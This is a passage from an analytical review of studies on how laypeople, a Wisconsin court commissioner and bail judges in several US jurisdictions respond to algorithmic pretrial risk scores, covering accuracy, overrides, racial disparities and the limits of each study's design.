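Feedback had the opposite effect from the one Lin and colleagues found for violent crime. After learning their first outcome, participants agreed with the model much less often and gave more forecasts of 0 or 100 per cent. Many seem to have started forecasting in yes-or-no terms, like the outcomes they were shown. Squared error heavily penalises confident forecasts that turn out to be wrong, whereas Lin and colleagues' measure of correct predictions treats a forecast of 51 per cent the same as one of 99.

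### Could participants tell when the model was wrong?

In the first experiment, participants who were more confident in their forecasts did slightly worse, and their ratings of the model's accuracy were unrelated to how well it had done on the cases they saw. In the second, nobody could reliably judge the model's accuracy, however its forecasts were presented. When the model's forecasts were better, participants assessing defendants did not rely on it more, and in three of the five groups that saw its forecasts they relied on it less. Green and Chen conclude that courts cannot assume that the person making the final decision will notice a risk tool's errors.

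The conclusion is reasonable, but the test was hard. Most participants never learned whether the defendants reoffended. Everyone in an experiment used the same model, so its accuracy varied between sets of 25 or 40 defendants largely by chance. A well-made forecast of 60 per cent also counted as poor whenever the defendant did not reoffend, which nobody could have known from the profile. The group that received feedback was no better at judging the model, although 40 cases may be too few to learn from.

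The profiles also gave participants little basis for correcting the model. Apart from race and gender, they contained only the five facts the model had already used, so someone who raised a forecast because of a long criminal record was usually counting that record twice.

### Black and white defendants

Green and Chen measured the model's influence on a scale where 0 means people ignored its forecast and 1 means they adopted it. The average influence in the first experiment was 0.61. When the model's forecast was lower than people's own would have been, it had the same influence for Black and white defendants. When the forecast was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants.

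In those cases, the model's forecast raised people's own forecasts by an average of 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 points for white defendants, a small difference in practice. The difference was not statistically significant when Green and Chen averaged the forecasts for each defendant, but it was when they analysed every forecast separately.

Participants also predicted a higher risk than the model did in 30 per cent of forecasts about Black defendants and 22 per cent of those about white defendants. Race did not explain these departures from the model once Green and Chen accounted for the charge and criminal record. Participants added to the risk of people with previous arrests or missed court dates, who were more often Black, although the model had already included these facts. Race was separately associated with the model's influence when the model gave the higher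 forecast. The defendants were real people whose cases differed in many ways, so the experiment cannot fully separate reactions to race from reactions to factors correlated with it.

The score improved forecasts for both Black and white defendants, closing about 59 per cent of the gap between people's unaided performance and the model's. But a large difference in false positives remained. If a forecast above 50 per cent counts as a prediction that the defendant would violate his release, people who saw the score wrongly flagged 18.3 per cent of Black defendants and 9.0 per cent of white defendants.

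In the second experiment, the same pattern of influence appeared under every form of presentation, but it was weakest among people who made their own forecast before seeing the model's. This order reduced the racial difference in the model's upward influence by about four-fifths compared with showing the model's forecast from the start. It also produced the most accurate forecasts.

### When people have to make a decision

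A bail decision also depends on how much weight the judge gives to risk. Green and Chen (2021) found that people who saw risk scores became more averse to risk, which changed how they made decisions about pretrial release and lending. Chen described the results in *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a talk at the machine learning conference NeurIPS.

Even if a risk score is accurate, seeing it may lead someone to give risk more weight and the defendant's liberty less. A score could therefore make forecasts more accurate and also make decisions harsher. An experiment that collects only forecasts would not show the change in decisions.

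### Can laypeople stand in for judges?

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues argue that laypeople are in some ways better subjects than judges. Judges bring habits from their own courts, and some already use a risk tool, which would make it hard to isolate the effect of the advice. This is a good reason to use laypeople to compare two ways of presenting a score, but it does not show that judges would respond the same way.

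Some evidence suggests that judges have weaknesses similar to those of laypeople when making predictions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite experiments in which professional judges neglected how common an outcome was, much as Lin and colleagues' participants did. They also cite Dhami and Ayton's experiment, in which a two-factor rule best described the bail decisions of three-quarters of those tested. Lin and colleagues mention several earlier studies in which risk tools predicted reoffending better than judges and correctional officers did.

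Studies of real bail decisions have found similar results. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that judges respond to "noise" as if it were useful information. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's account, judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 per cent almost as often as those with a risk of 48 per cent. They were too lenient with high-risk people facing minor charges and too strict with low-risk people facing serious ones. Green and Chen cite an analysis which found that judges in Broward County penalised Black defendants more harshly than white ones for crossing into a higher risk category.

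Other evidence weakens the comparison between lay participants and judges. Judges see police reports and hear from lawyers, while the participants read a few facts that researchers had chosen because they predict crime. This probably helped the laypeople predict better than they would have in a courtroom, with its distractions. But the experiments also left out useful information that a judge may have and the tool lacks. Judges also use the same tool for years and have to answer for their decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find little sign that judges over-rely on risk scores.

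Even among laypeople, how much the score influenced predictions depended heavily on the procedure. Participants who had already committed to a yes-or-no answer seldom changed it, whereas those who saw a percentage before making a forecast gave it more weight than their own judgement. Neither result reliably estimates how often a judge would follow a score. A user study with the Catalan prison tool RisCanvi took a more direct approach by giving professionals and laypeople the same task.

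Laypeople's difficulty in spotting a risk tool's misses is more likely to apply to judges too, at least when judges have only the information the tool uses, because legal training does not supply the missing evidence. Studies of real courts are needed to show whether judges correct a tool's errors when they have more information.

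## The randomized trial of a bail risk score in Dane County, Wisconsin

From 2017 to 2019, a court in Dane County, Wisconsin, took part in an experiment on the PSA. The official who set bail saw the score in about half of his cases. Unlike the laypeople in the online studies, he also read a police account of each arrest and heard from lawyers on both sides. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) say they believe this was the first real-world randomized trial of how a risk score affects judges' decisions, although researchers had tested bail guidelines in similar trials decades earlier.

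Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab ran the trial with the county. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that paid to develop the PSA, supported the research.

### The hearing and the printout

People arrested and held in custody in Dane County have a "first appearance" in court about two days later. In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) describe sessions in which 20 to 40 people came before the court in an afternoon, for three to seven minutes each. A prosecutor and a public defender spoke briefly, and the official then chose either a signature bond, which lets the defendant leave without paying if he promises to return, or a cash bond, which requires him to deposit money before he can leave. Wisconsin has no commercial bail bond industry, so he cannot pay a company to post the money.

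The PSA gives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of a new arrest, plus a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A separate set of rules, the Decision Making Framework, turns these into a recommendation. The scoring is the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction writes its own framework to suit its laws, policies and resources, so the same scores can lead to different recommendations in different counties. The official received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them.

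The research papers call this official "the judge", but he was a court commissioner, Jason Hanson. Greiner and colleagues report that he conducted "the overwhelming majority" of the hearings, so the trial is close to a study of one man. He told the researchers that he looked first at the score for missing court and the missed dates behind it. He paid little attention to the violence flag, and he paid less attention to the recommendation than to the scores because he doubted that the framework rested on evidence. He still thought the tool improved his decisions, and he said he would "be astonished" if the printout turned out to have no effect on missed court dates, new crimes or time in jail.

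### Even and odd case numbers

A clerk numbered new cases in sequence. Court staff calculated the PSA for every case but printed it only if the case number was even. This made the assignment practically random, since nobody could arrange for a defendant to get an even number.

The county assigned cases in this way for 30 months, and the researchers planned to follow each defendant for two years. The two main papers on the trial use only the first 12 months of cases and one year of follow-up. Those 12 months included 2,262 arrests, or 1,891 cases counting only each person's first. Greiner and colleagues expected to publish a final report in mid-2022. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) still analysed the interim data and asked readers to treat the results as an illustration of their method.

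### Small shifts in both directions

Hanson set cash bail in 25.2 per cent of cases without the score and 25.6 per cent with it. The counts in Ben-Michael and colleagues show that he did not ignore the printout, even though the two rates are nearly the same.

| Share given cash bail | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation was a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Recommendation was cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |

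The printout made him somewhat more lenient with people it classed as safer and stricter with those it classed as riskier, and the two shifts cancelled out overall. Greiner and colleagues describe the change as statistically significant but mild.

His decision differed from the recommendation in 24 per cent of the cases where he saw it, which is how often he rejected its advice. The two also differed in 30 per cent of the cases where he did not see it, so most of his apparent agreement with the recommendation did not depend on reading it. When his decision differed, it was usually more lenient.

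### Counting errors that nobody can see

A shift towards the recommendation could have made the judge's decisions better or worse. To find out which, the researchers had to deal with the selective labels problem, which is that nobody knows how a defendant who got cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond.

Imai, Jiang and colleagues define three types of defendant. A "safe" defendant does not offend whatever the court decides, a "preventable" one offends only if given a signature bond, and a "risky" one offends either way, which is possible because many people pay cash bail and are released. A helpful score would lead to more cash bail for preventable defendants and less for safe ones. Each defendant receives only one decision, so the researchers could not observe his type and instead estimated the mix of types from the records. Their method assumes that nothing missing from the records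 influenced both the bail decision and the defendant's later behaviour. Hanson heard information in court that the researchers did not have, so they also tested how much their results would change if that assumption were false.

Imai and colleagues found that the score had little overall effect on decisions or on defendants' behaviour. They also saw hints that it made Hanson more lenient with women and stricter with men it rated as risky. The evidence for greater leniency with women is weak, since signature bonds went to 155 of 196 women without the score and 171 of 204 with it, a difference that chance could easily produce.

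Ben-Michael and colleagues use a simpler definition of error that needs fewer assumptions. They ask only how a person would behave on a signature bond. Giving one to somebody who then offends is a false negative, and demanding cash from somebody who would not have offended is a false positive. The counts of new arrests in the earlier paper by Imai and colleagues show how the method works:

| Out of every 100 defendants | Without the score | With the score |
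|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, later arrested | 22.4 | 21.3 |
| Signature bond, not arrested | 52.4 | 53.1 |
| Cash bail, behaviour on a signature bond unknown | 25.2 | 25.6 |

The first row contains the false negatives, which were about one per 100 lower with the score. The false positives are an unknown share of the last row. Because assignment was random, both groups should contain about the same share of people who would not be arrested on a signature bond. With the score, 0.7 more of these people per 100 defendants got a signature bond, so 0.7 fewer must have been needlessly required to post cash. Together, these changes make just under two fewer errors per 100 defendants, although the total number of errors remains unknown.

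With the score, the same calculation gives about one more error per 100 for missed court dates and about two more for violent crime. Differences this small could all be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated records, adjusted for defendants' characteristics, and found no statistically significant change for any of the three outcomes. They also found no sign that seeing the recommendations helped Hanson choose the right ones to reject.

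Their method assumes that the score affects defendants only through the bail decision, but the field report gives two reasons to doubt this. Hanson usually mentioned the printout when he announced his decision in front of the defendant. When he ordered supervision, pretrial staff generally took its level from the printout if there was one and used their own judgement if there was not. The score could therefore have led to different supervision for two similar people with signature bonds. Ben-Michael and colleagues left supervision conditions out of their analysis. The problem may be small in practice, since Greiner and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in missed court dates or new arrests.

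### Following the recommendation every time

The court never let the formula decide a case, but staff had calculated its recommendation for everyone. Ben-Michael and colleagues could therefore examine how the court would have done if it had always followed those recommendations.

This comparison depends only on the cases where Hanson and the recommendation disagreed. Among the cases without a printout, Hanson gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom the recommendation was cash bail, and their later behaviour is known. He demanded cash from 89 people for whom the recommendation was a signature bond, and it is unknown how they would have behaved without that demand. If 125 of the 195 stayed out of trouble, following the recommendation would have meant 125 needless demands for cash that Hanson avoided. He made at most 89 needless demands that the recommendation would have avoided. The recommendation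 would therefore have produced at least 36 more false positives than Hanson did, whatever the 89 would have done.

The researchers calculated such limits from the real outcomes. They could narrow the limits by using both halves of the trial, because Hanson released more of the people with a favourable recommendation when he had the printout, which let the researchers observe more outcomes.

The researchers found that the recommendation alone would have produced substantially more false positives (needless demands for cash) than Hanson did, while false negatives generally did not differ significantly. When both errors counted equally, the recommendation did clearly worse for violent crime. The paper's introduction makes the same claim about missed court dates, but in the more detailed analysis the recommendation did clearly worse there only if a needless demand counted at least 1.63 times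 as much as a missed date. For violent crime, Hanson did better even if a needless demand counted only 0.35 times as much as a violent offence. They tried weights from 0.01 to 100, and the recommendation alone was not clearly better at any of them.

In the March 2024 version of the paper, Ben-Michael and colleagues report that the recommendation produced more false positives for non-white defendants than for white defendants, while Hanson's decisions showed no such disparity. The PSA does not use race, but it relies heavily on criminal history. The October version no longer mentions the disparity in its abstract, but it still describes the excess of needless cash bail as particularly strong for non-white defendants.

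The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open-source language model, and instructed it to decide as a Dane County judge would. Its decisions would also have required cash bail needlessly more often than Hanson's did.

These results partly reflect the threshold the county set for recommending cash bail. About 5 per cent of defendants were arrested for a violent crime, but the framework recommended cash bail for 36 per cent, so even a score that ranked everyone perfectly would have produced mostly false positives for violent crime. A framework that recommended cash bail less often might have done better with the same scores. Hanson had suspected that the recommendations came from a debate about community standards, and such a debate could produce a cut-off that was too harsh.

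### How much the null result can rule out

The trial gives good evidence that Hanson did not simply defer to the printout. If he had followed every recommendation he saw, he would have set cash bail in 35 per cent of those cases, but he set it in 26 per cent.

The trial provides less evidence about whether the score helped Hanson. By a rough calculation from the raw counts, the estimated change in his errors has a margin of about seven percentage points either way for new arrests, and about five for violent crime. Seeing the recommendation raised his agreement with it by 5.6 points. If it only ever moved him towards the recommendation, it changed about six decisions in 100. Even if all six had corrected a mistake, the improvement for new arrests would have fallen within the margin of error. Ben-Michael and colleagues call their estimates relatively precise, and their adjustments should have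 narrowed the margin somewhat. The trial detected no effect on Hanson's errors, but the data still can't exclude a modest benefit or a modest harm.

Another reason for caution is that one commissioner, Hanson, decided all 1,891 cases. They provide a good deal of evidence about him but very little about how commissioners differ. In another US city, most judges who overrode a bail algorithm did worse than the algorithm would have. Hanson may have been unusually good at the job, and a defence lawyer and a prosecutor appeared before him at every hearing, which not every jurisdiction provides.

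The definition of an error is also open to dispute. Wisconsin courts may set cash bail only at the amount needed to make the defendant come back. Hanson was therefore mostly concerned with missed court dates, and it is a little unfair to count it as an error when he did not demand cash from someone who attended every hearing but was arrested for something else. Giving both kinds of error equal weight is also a value judgement, which a trial cannot settle.

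### A commissioner who learned to guess the score

Randomizing by case creates a further difficulty when the same person decides cases with and without the score, because experience with the score can influence decisions made without it. Hanson told the researchers that, as he became familiar with the PSA, he got better at guessing what it would have been in cases without a printout. He could look up much of a defendant's record himself on the courtroom computer. The county had introduced the score a month before the trial began, so he had already used it when he decided his first case in the comparison group.

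Suppose the judge would make 30 errors per 100 cases if he had never seen a risk score, and makes 26 when he has the printout. If what he learns from the printouts also reduces his errors to 28 in cases without one, the trial will show an improvement of two errors per 100 cases, when the true benefit of introducing the score is four. If relying on printouts instead made him careless without them, the trial would exaggerate the benefit.

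Wang and Baiocchi (2026) analyse this problem, mainly with medicine in mind, in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*. They distinguish between the effect of introducing a tool for every decision, the effect of seeing it for the first time, and the change in a person's unaided decisions after long use. They show that randomizing case by case gives a biased estimate of the first effect if people gradually become too trusting, start ignoring the tool, or learn when to trust it. They reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic advice, of which only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over time.

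Imai, Jiang and colleagues looked for signs that a printout in one case affected decisions in later ones and found none. Wang and Baiocchi point out that this test may have been too weak to detect an effect. The 5.6-point difference in agreement shows that Hanson had not fully learned to reproduce the recommendation, so some contrast between the two groups remained.

Wang and Baiocchi recommend randomizing the decision-makers instead. Some would always have the tool, some would never have it, and others would start or stop using it at different times. Dane County could not have done this with one commissioner, and even a large court might struggle to find enough judges.

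### Harsher judges in Utah

The Dane County trial is one of a series with similar designs. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports data on 9,855 cases from four Utah counties. Judges there made the first bail decision from files alone, with no hearing, so defendants could not know whether the judge had seen a score, and the researchers could obtain nearly everything the judge had read. The researchers also randomized by defendant, so anyone arrested again stayed in the same group. Each judge still handled cases with and without scores, so the problem of learning remains.

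In Dane County the recommendation was usually harsher than the commissioner, and in Utah the judges were much harsher than the recommendation.

| Decision compared with the recommendation | Dane, without score | Dane, with score | Utah, without score | Utah, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |
| Harsher | 9% | 7% | 53% | 46% |
| More lenient | 21% | 17% | 5% | 6% |

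Seeing the score raised judges' agreement with the recommendation by about six percentage points in both places, although agreement started at very different levels. In Utah, the shift was mostly toward release without cash bail, which rose from 18 per cent of defendants when judges had no score to 24 per cent when they had one. The effect of a risk score on how many people a court releases seems to depend heavily on how strict the court already is. Even with the score, Utah judges rejected the recommendation in about half of all cases, nearly always by requiring cash from someone the framework would have released without it.

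Whether the extra releases were an improvement depends on how bad one thinks cash bail is. *Triage Score* compares decisions with and without the PSA under many combinations of weights for different harms, including regret when a judge demands cash from someone who would have stayed out of trouble anyway. The more weight cash bail is given, the wider the range of other assumptions under which the judges did better with the score. Under some combinations, the data favour neither the decisions made with the score nor those made without it.

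## Bail judges who overrode an algorithm in one US city

While the Dane County trial followed one commissioner, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges who all used the same risk tool in a large, unnamed mid-Atlantic city. Their data cover 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. They asked whether judges who override the tool are using relevant facts that it leaves out or reacting to things that have no bearing on risk.

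Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the tool would have done alone, and that the other 10 per cent did better. They report the same main results in the version of the paper that the Review of Economic Studies later accepted.

### What the judges saw and decided

The city was one of the first in the country to adopt a pretrial risk tool, which it developed from local records and updated several times. For each defendant, judges received a report with a recommendation and two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The tool recommended detention for defendants with the highest new-arrest score and release for everyone else, sometimes with regular check-ins by phone or in person.

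The report also contained facts that did not affect the scores, including details of the charge, the defendant's address, race and gender, and whether they had a telephone. A pretrial officer could add aggravating factors, such as a threat to the victim, and could recommend departing from the tool. Officers recommended a departure in about 8 per cent of cases, nearly always to urge detention. Angelova and colleagues use "private information" to mean everything a judge knows that the tool does not use.

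Judges generally made up their minds from this report before the hearing. The hearing, held by video link, usually took less than five minutes, and a prosecutor almost never attended.

| Tool's recommendation | Cases | Judge's outcome differed |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 31,992 | 3,784 (12%) |
| Detain | 5,863 | 3,142 (54%) |

Judges overrode 18 per cent of the tool's recommendations. They were far more likely to reject a recommendation to detain than one to release, but the tool made so few recommendations to detain that judges kept more people in jail against its advice than they released against it. The advice still had some influence, as release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the exact score where the recommendation changed from release to detain.

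These counts treat anyone who got out before trial as released, including people who paid money bail, and anyone who did not pay as detained. Of the 3,142 people released against the tool's advice, 82 per cent had been given money bail. Some judges may have set an amount they expected to keep the person in jail. Whether the study records an override can therefore depend on how much money the defendant had as well as the judge's view of the risk.

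### Comparing a judge with the tool at the same release rate

A strict judge may see fewer of her released defendants arrested than a lenient judge does, even if she is no better at predicting who will be arrested. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge's results with those the tool would have had if it had released the same number of people, starting with the lowest scores. If a judge overrides the tool only because she is more lenient than its designers, she would release the same people as this adjusted tool and get the same results. If she ranks defendants differently, the comparison shows whether her ranking or the tool's is better.

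The approach builds on *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, in which Kleinberg and colleagues compared an algorithm with judges who worked without one and concluded that the algorithm could do substantially better. The judges in the later study saw the tool's advice, so that study compares a judge using the tool with the tool alone.

The adjusted tool would release some people whom the judge detained, so the selective labels problem arises again. Angelova and colleagues estimate the missing outcomes from other judges' decisions, with a method that Arnold, Dobbie and Hull had used to study racial disparities in New York City's bail decisions. Assignment to judges was nearly random because the court ran day and night with judges on rotating shifts, and people arrested at the same time and place got whichever judge was on duty.

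A made-up example shows the steps. A judge handles 1,000 defendants and releases 800, of whom 128 (16 per cent) miss court or face a new arrest. The tool would have released the 800 with the lowest scores. To estimate how those 800 would have behaved, the researcher looks at how other judges treated the lowest-scoring 80 per cent of their own defendants:

- One judge released 80 per cent of that group, and 12 per cent of those released got into trouble.
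- Another judge released 90 per cent of the group, and 12.5 per cent got into trouble.
- A straight line through these two points reaches 13 per cent when a judge releases the whole group.

Following the tool's ranking would therefore have led to 104 failures (13 per cent of 800), and the judge's departures from it produced 24 more. The researcher can also draw the line for all defendants, whatever their score. If that line ends at 14 per cent, releasing 800 people by lottery would have led to 112 failures, so this judge did worse than a lottery. She released 128 of the 140 people in the full thousand who would have got into trouble, which means that only 12 of the 200 people she detained would have done so.

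The researchers drew such lines through the results of all 62 judges at nine score cut-offs, then compared each judge with the tool.

### Nine in ten did worse than the tool

Misconduct here means a missed court date or a new arrest. Among the people judges released, it was on average 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent, more common than it would have been if the tool had chosen the same number of people to release.

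The 90 per cent figure is an estimate. In the raw results, 76 per cent of judges did worse than the tool, but many judges had too few cases for a reliable result, so some were misclassified by chance. The researchers used a statistical correction to estimate the true share. The margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, so the share of judges who beat the tool could be anywhere from almost none to about a fifth.

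Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69 per cent of judges did worse than random release, and remark that most could have done better by flipping a coin. This claim is much less secure, as their own checks show:

| Version of the analysis | Worse than the tool | Worse than random release |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 90% | 69% |
| Curved lines instead of straight ones | 98% | 92% |
| No adjustment for time and shift | 97% | 41% |
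| Missed court dates only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |
| Violent arrests only | 94% | 92% |

Among people charged with felonies, only 14 per cent of judges did worse than random release, compared with 80 per cent for other defendants.

The claim that judges did worse than random release is fragile because it depends on an estimate of how all defendants would have behaved if released, including those with the highest scores, whom judges often detained. The main estimate is that 14.7 per cent would have got into trouble, compared with 15.9 per cent of those the judges released. By a rough calculation, this implies a rate of only about 9 per cent among those they detained. That would be surprising, since the detained had about 16 previous arrests on average and the released about eight. If the estimate for all defendants were one standard error higher, the rate among the detained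 would be about 15 per cent, and the judges as a group would look no worse than random release.

The comparison with the tool is more reliable. It relies mostly on people with lower scores, and at those scores at least one judge generally released everybody, so the researchers had little to extrapolate. When they used the lines only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about everyone beyond that point, the share of judges who did worse than the tool stayed between 87 and 90 per cent. Some use of the other judges' results is essential, however, because assuming the best or worst about every detained person gives a share anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent.

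A judge who did worse than the tool may have made many good overrides and even more bad ones, so neither figure means that nine in ten overrides were wrong.

### What the better judges did differently

To compare good and bad judges, Angelova and colleagues divided them into a "high-skill" group of 19 and a "low-skill" group of 43. The high-skill group is much larger than the 10 per cent of judges thought to beat the tool. It includes every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the tool was below 90 per cent, so some of its members probably did worse.

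The two groups of judges overrode the tool about equally often, at similar scores and for people with similar criminal records. Experience, gender, race, political party and a law degree did not reliably predict which group a judge belonged to, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

Angelova and colleagues then built models that imitated each group's decisions using only the facts the tool uses. The two models performed about equally well, and slightly worse than the tool. The misconduct rate among defendants was 1.7 percentage points lower under the high-skill judges than under their model, and 2.8 points higher under the low-skill judges than under theirs. The researchers infer that information the tool doesn't use helped the high-skill judges and misled the low-skill ones.

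Some of this difference must be luck. A judge whose released defendants happened to behave well was more likely to be placed in the high-skill group, and the same luck would make her look better than her imitation. But luck cannot explain all of the difference, because the pattern persisted when the researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. A judge whose predicted rate was one point worse based on the earlier cases was, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the later ones.

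The risk reports give some idea of which facts mattered. Among people with the same score and otherwise similar reports, each fact changed the chance of release by this many percentage points:

| Fact in the report | High-skill judges | Low-skill judges |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-state address | −3.3 | −9.1 |
| No telephone number | −6.4 | −9.6 |
| Violent charge involving an adult | −4.4 | −2.0 |
| Aggravating factor | −0.5 | +2.3 |

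According to Angelova and colleagues, an out-of-state address and a missing telephone number were weak predictors of misconduct, whereas violent charges and aggravating factors did predict it. Low-skill judges thus gave too much weight to the address and too little to the aggravating factors. The paper does not print the results on how well each fact predicted misconduct. These habits explain only a small part of the difference, since just 3 per cent of defendants lived out of state. Everything in the reports accounted for about one point of the low-skill judges' 3.5-point disadvantage against the tool. The researchers could not identify any pattern in the rest from the reports, so they describe it as noise and inconsistency.

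Judges were inconsistent partly because they reacted to recent cases. After a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, the judge released 5.4 percentage points fewer of the other, unrelated defendants over the next four shifts. The drop was 10 points for non-white defendants and less than one point for white defendants. Release rates then returned to normal, and there was no detectable fall in misconduct among those released. The reaction seems to have come from the low-skill judges, although the difference between them and the other judges narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They may have overestimated the risk or feared blame if another release went wrong.

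Low-skill judges were also about 10 percentage points more likely to require money bail, while high-skill judges more often ordered supervision, treatment for drug or alcohol problems, or no contact with the victim. In a survey that 28 judges completed, high-skill judges reported giving less weight to race and more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

These differences complicate the claim that the better judges were better forecasters. If supervision or treatment prevents some offences, a judge who orders more of it will have a lower misconduct rate even if she releases the same people. The method assumes that a defendant would behave the same way whichever judge released him, so it attributes any benefit of a judge's conditions to her choice of whom to release.

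The evidence that the most accurate judges were also fairer is weaker. Angelova and colleagues measured how much more often each judge released white than non-white defendants who were equally likely to get into trouble. About a third of the judges had a smaller gap than the tool would have produced, and judges with small gaps were more likely to be in the high-skill group. But when they compared judges by individual estimated performance instead of by group, they found no relationship between accuracy and the racial gap.

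### Taking the decision away from judges

Angelova and colleagues estimate the effects of only one limit on discretion, letting the tool decide every case. They calculate that if the tool released as many people as the judges did, there would be about 300 fewer offences and missed court dates a year, worth about $2.8 million. The city could also release everyone, about 1,950 more people a year, and the misconduct rate among those released would still be lower than under the judges. They put the gain in earnings and government benefits at about $58 million a year.

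The second option would lower the misconduct rate among released defendants from 15.9 to 14.7 per cent. But because it would release everyone, the number who commit misconduct would rise from about 13 to about 15 in every 100 defendants. Whether ending pretrial detention is worth that increase is a question of values. The 14.7 per cent estimate relies on the same uncertain figure as the comparison with random release.

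Full automation would also remove whatever the best judges contribute. A court might prefer to restrict only the weaker judges, but the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them reliably. Angelova and colleagues suggest instead that courts teach judges which facts matter, for example by telling them to consider a defendant's finances before setting money bail. They also suggest giving judges regular feedback on the people they released, but they did not test either idea.

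### Did the judges want something else?

Like some other studies, this one treats bail decisions as forecasts, so a judge would count as a poor forecaster if she knowingly released a riskier defendant for some other reason, such as his having children to care for.

Angelova and colleagues reply that the law in this city allowed bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. They also repeated the analysis with different kinds of misconduct, with misconduct weighted by its cost to society, and separately by defendants' race, age, education and charge. In each of these groups, at least 74 per cent of judges did worse than the tool. This makes it unlikely that the low-skill judges simply cared more about violence or favoured one of these groups over another. It does not rule out concern for a defendant's children, because family circumstances vary within every group. Judges may also not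 have followed the law, and some of those surveyed reported giving weight to race. The researchers accept that judges with such aims would still have fallen short of their legal duty, but not necessarily because they misjudged the risk.

Researchers do not know what a judge wants or everything she knows. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) therefore concludes that a judge makes systematic prediction mistakes only if accurate predictions could not explain her decisions, given some assumptions about what she may care about. In a passage quoted in Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, he estimates that at least 20 per cent of judges in New York City make such mistakes about the risk of misconduct.

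This is far below 90 per cent, but the two figures are compatible because Rambachan's is a minimum and leaves out judges whose decisions some other motive could explain. A judge who makes no systematic mistakes can also do worse than a tool if her judgements vary from case to case for no good reason. His result is safer evidence that some judges misjudge risk, while the larger figure better indicates how a particular tool would have compared with the judges.

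### A good tool and a thin file

The 90 per cent figure also depends on the tool. This one was unusually well suited to its city, and a more sophisticated machine learning model that used the same facts reduced misconduct by only another 0.4 points. That model outperformed 95 per cent of judges. The same judges would probably have looked better against a tool developed elsewhere and never updated. The study also does not show that the tool was useless to the judges, because it had no comparison group of judges who worked without it.

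The result is therefore weak evidence about overrides in other courts. Judges in New York City override their tool more often. Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025) describes John Jay College research covering 2021 to 2023. In that period, the tool recommended unconditional release for nearly 80 per cent of people charged with felonies. Judges followed that advice about half the time for nonviolent felonies and less than a third of the time for violent ones. The article attributes unnecessary detention to these overrides, but their frequency alone cannot show how many were mistakes.

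The commissioner in Dane County did better than his tool's recommendations, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the result for the 62 judges, because the two studies made different comparisons. The Dane County researchers compared him with the recommendations as they stood, so he could impose less needless cash bail just by being more lenient, even if he ranked defendants no better than the PSA. Angelova and colleagues remove that advantage by comparing each judge with an algorithm that releases the same number of people.

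The commissioner also had a police account and the lawyers' arguments, while the judges in the mid-Atlantic city usually decided from a printed report, most of which was already used by the tool. These judges therefore usually had less private information that could make an override useful. If that explains part of the difference, better hearings might improve overrides more than restricting them would, though neither study tested this.

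## Risk scores across whole states: Kentucky, Virginia and Pennsylvania

Dane County had one commissioner and the mid-Atlantic city had 62 bail judges. When a whole state adopts risk scores, hundreds of judges receive the same kind of advice, in places with very different politics, caseloads and defendants. Judges in Kentucky and Virginia changed their decisions in response, but very often departed from the advice, and the changes weakened over time. Judges in a Pennsylvania interview study mostly ignored the tool.

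### Kentucky's default of no money bail

Kentucky judges usually set bail by telephone. Within 24 hours after an arrested person arrives at the jail, a pretrial officer calls a judge and describes the person and the alleged offence. The judge decides in a few minutes. The defendant is not on the call, and no prosecutor has reviewed the case.

From March 2011 to June 2013, officers scored defendants with the same version of the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment, a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions. A pending case added seven points, for example, and a history of drug or alcohol abuse added two. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high, and judges heard the level but not the points. A man with a pending case, a missed court date, a misdemeanour conviction and a history of drug abuse would score 13 and count as moderate. If he also had an earlier felony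 conviction, he would count as high risk.

Kentucky's House Bill 463 took effect in June 2011, after a decade in which the state's incarcerated population had grown considerably. It recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, and made no recommendation for people at high risk. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk". The law did not change how officers calculated the scores.

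The recommendation was far more lenient than existing practice. It covered the low and moderate groups, which made up about 90 per cent of cases, but judges had been allowing release without money bail in only 32 per cent. To match that rate, the legislature would have had to recommend such release only for scores below 4, instead of below 14.

Defendants who cannot pay money bail can spend a long time in jail, particularly in Kentucky, where commercial bond companies cannot post it for them. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man arrested in Fayette County in 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which the man could not pay, so he spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

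### Separating the recommendation from the score

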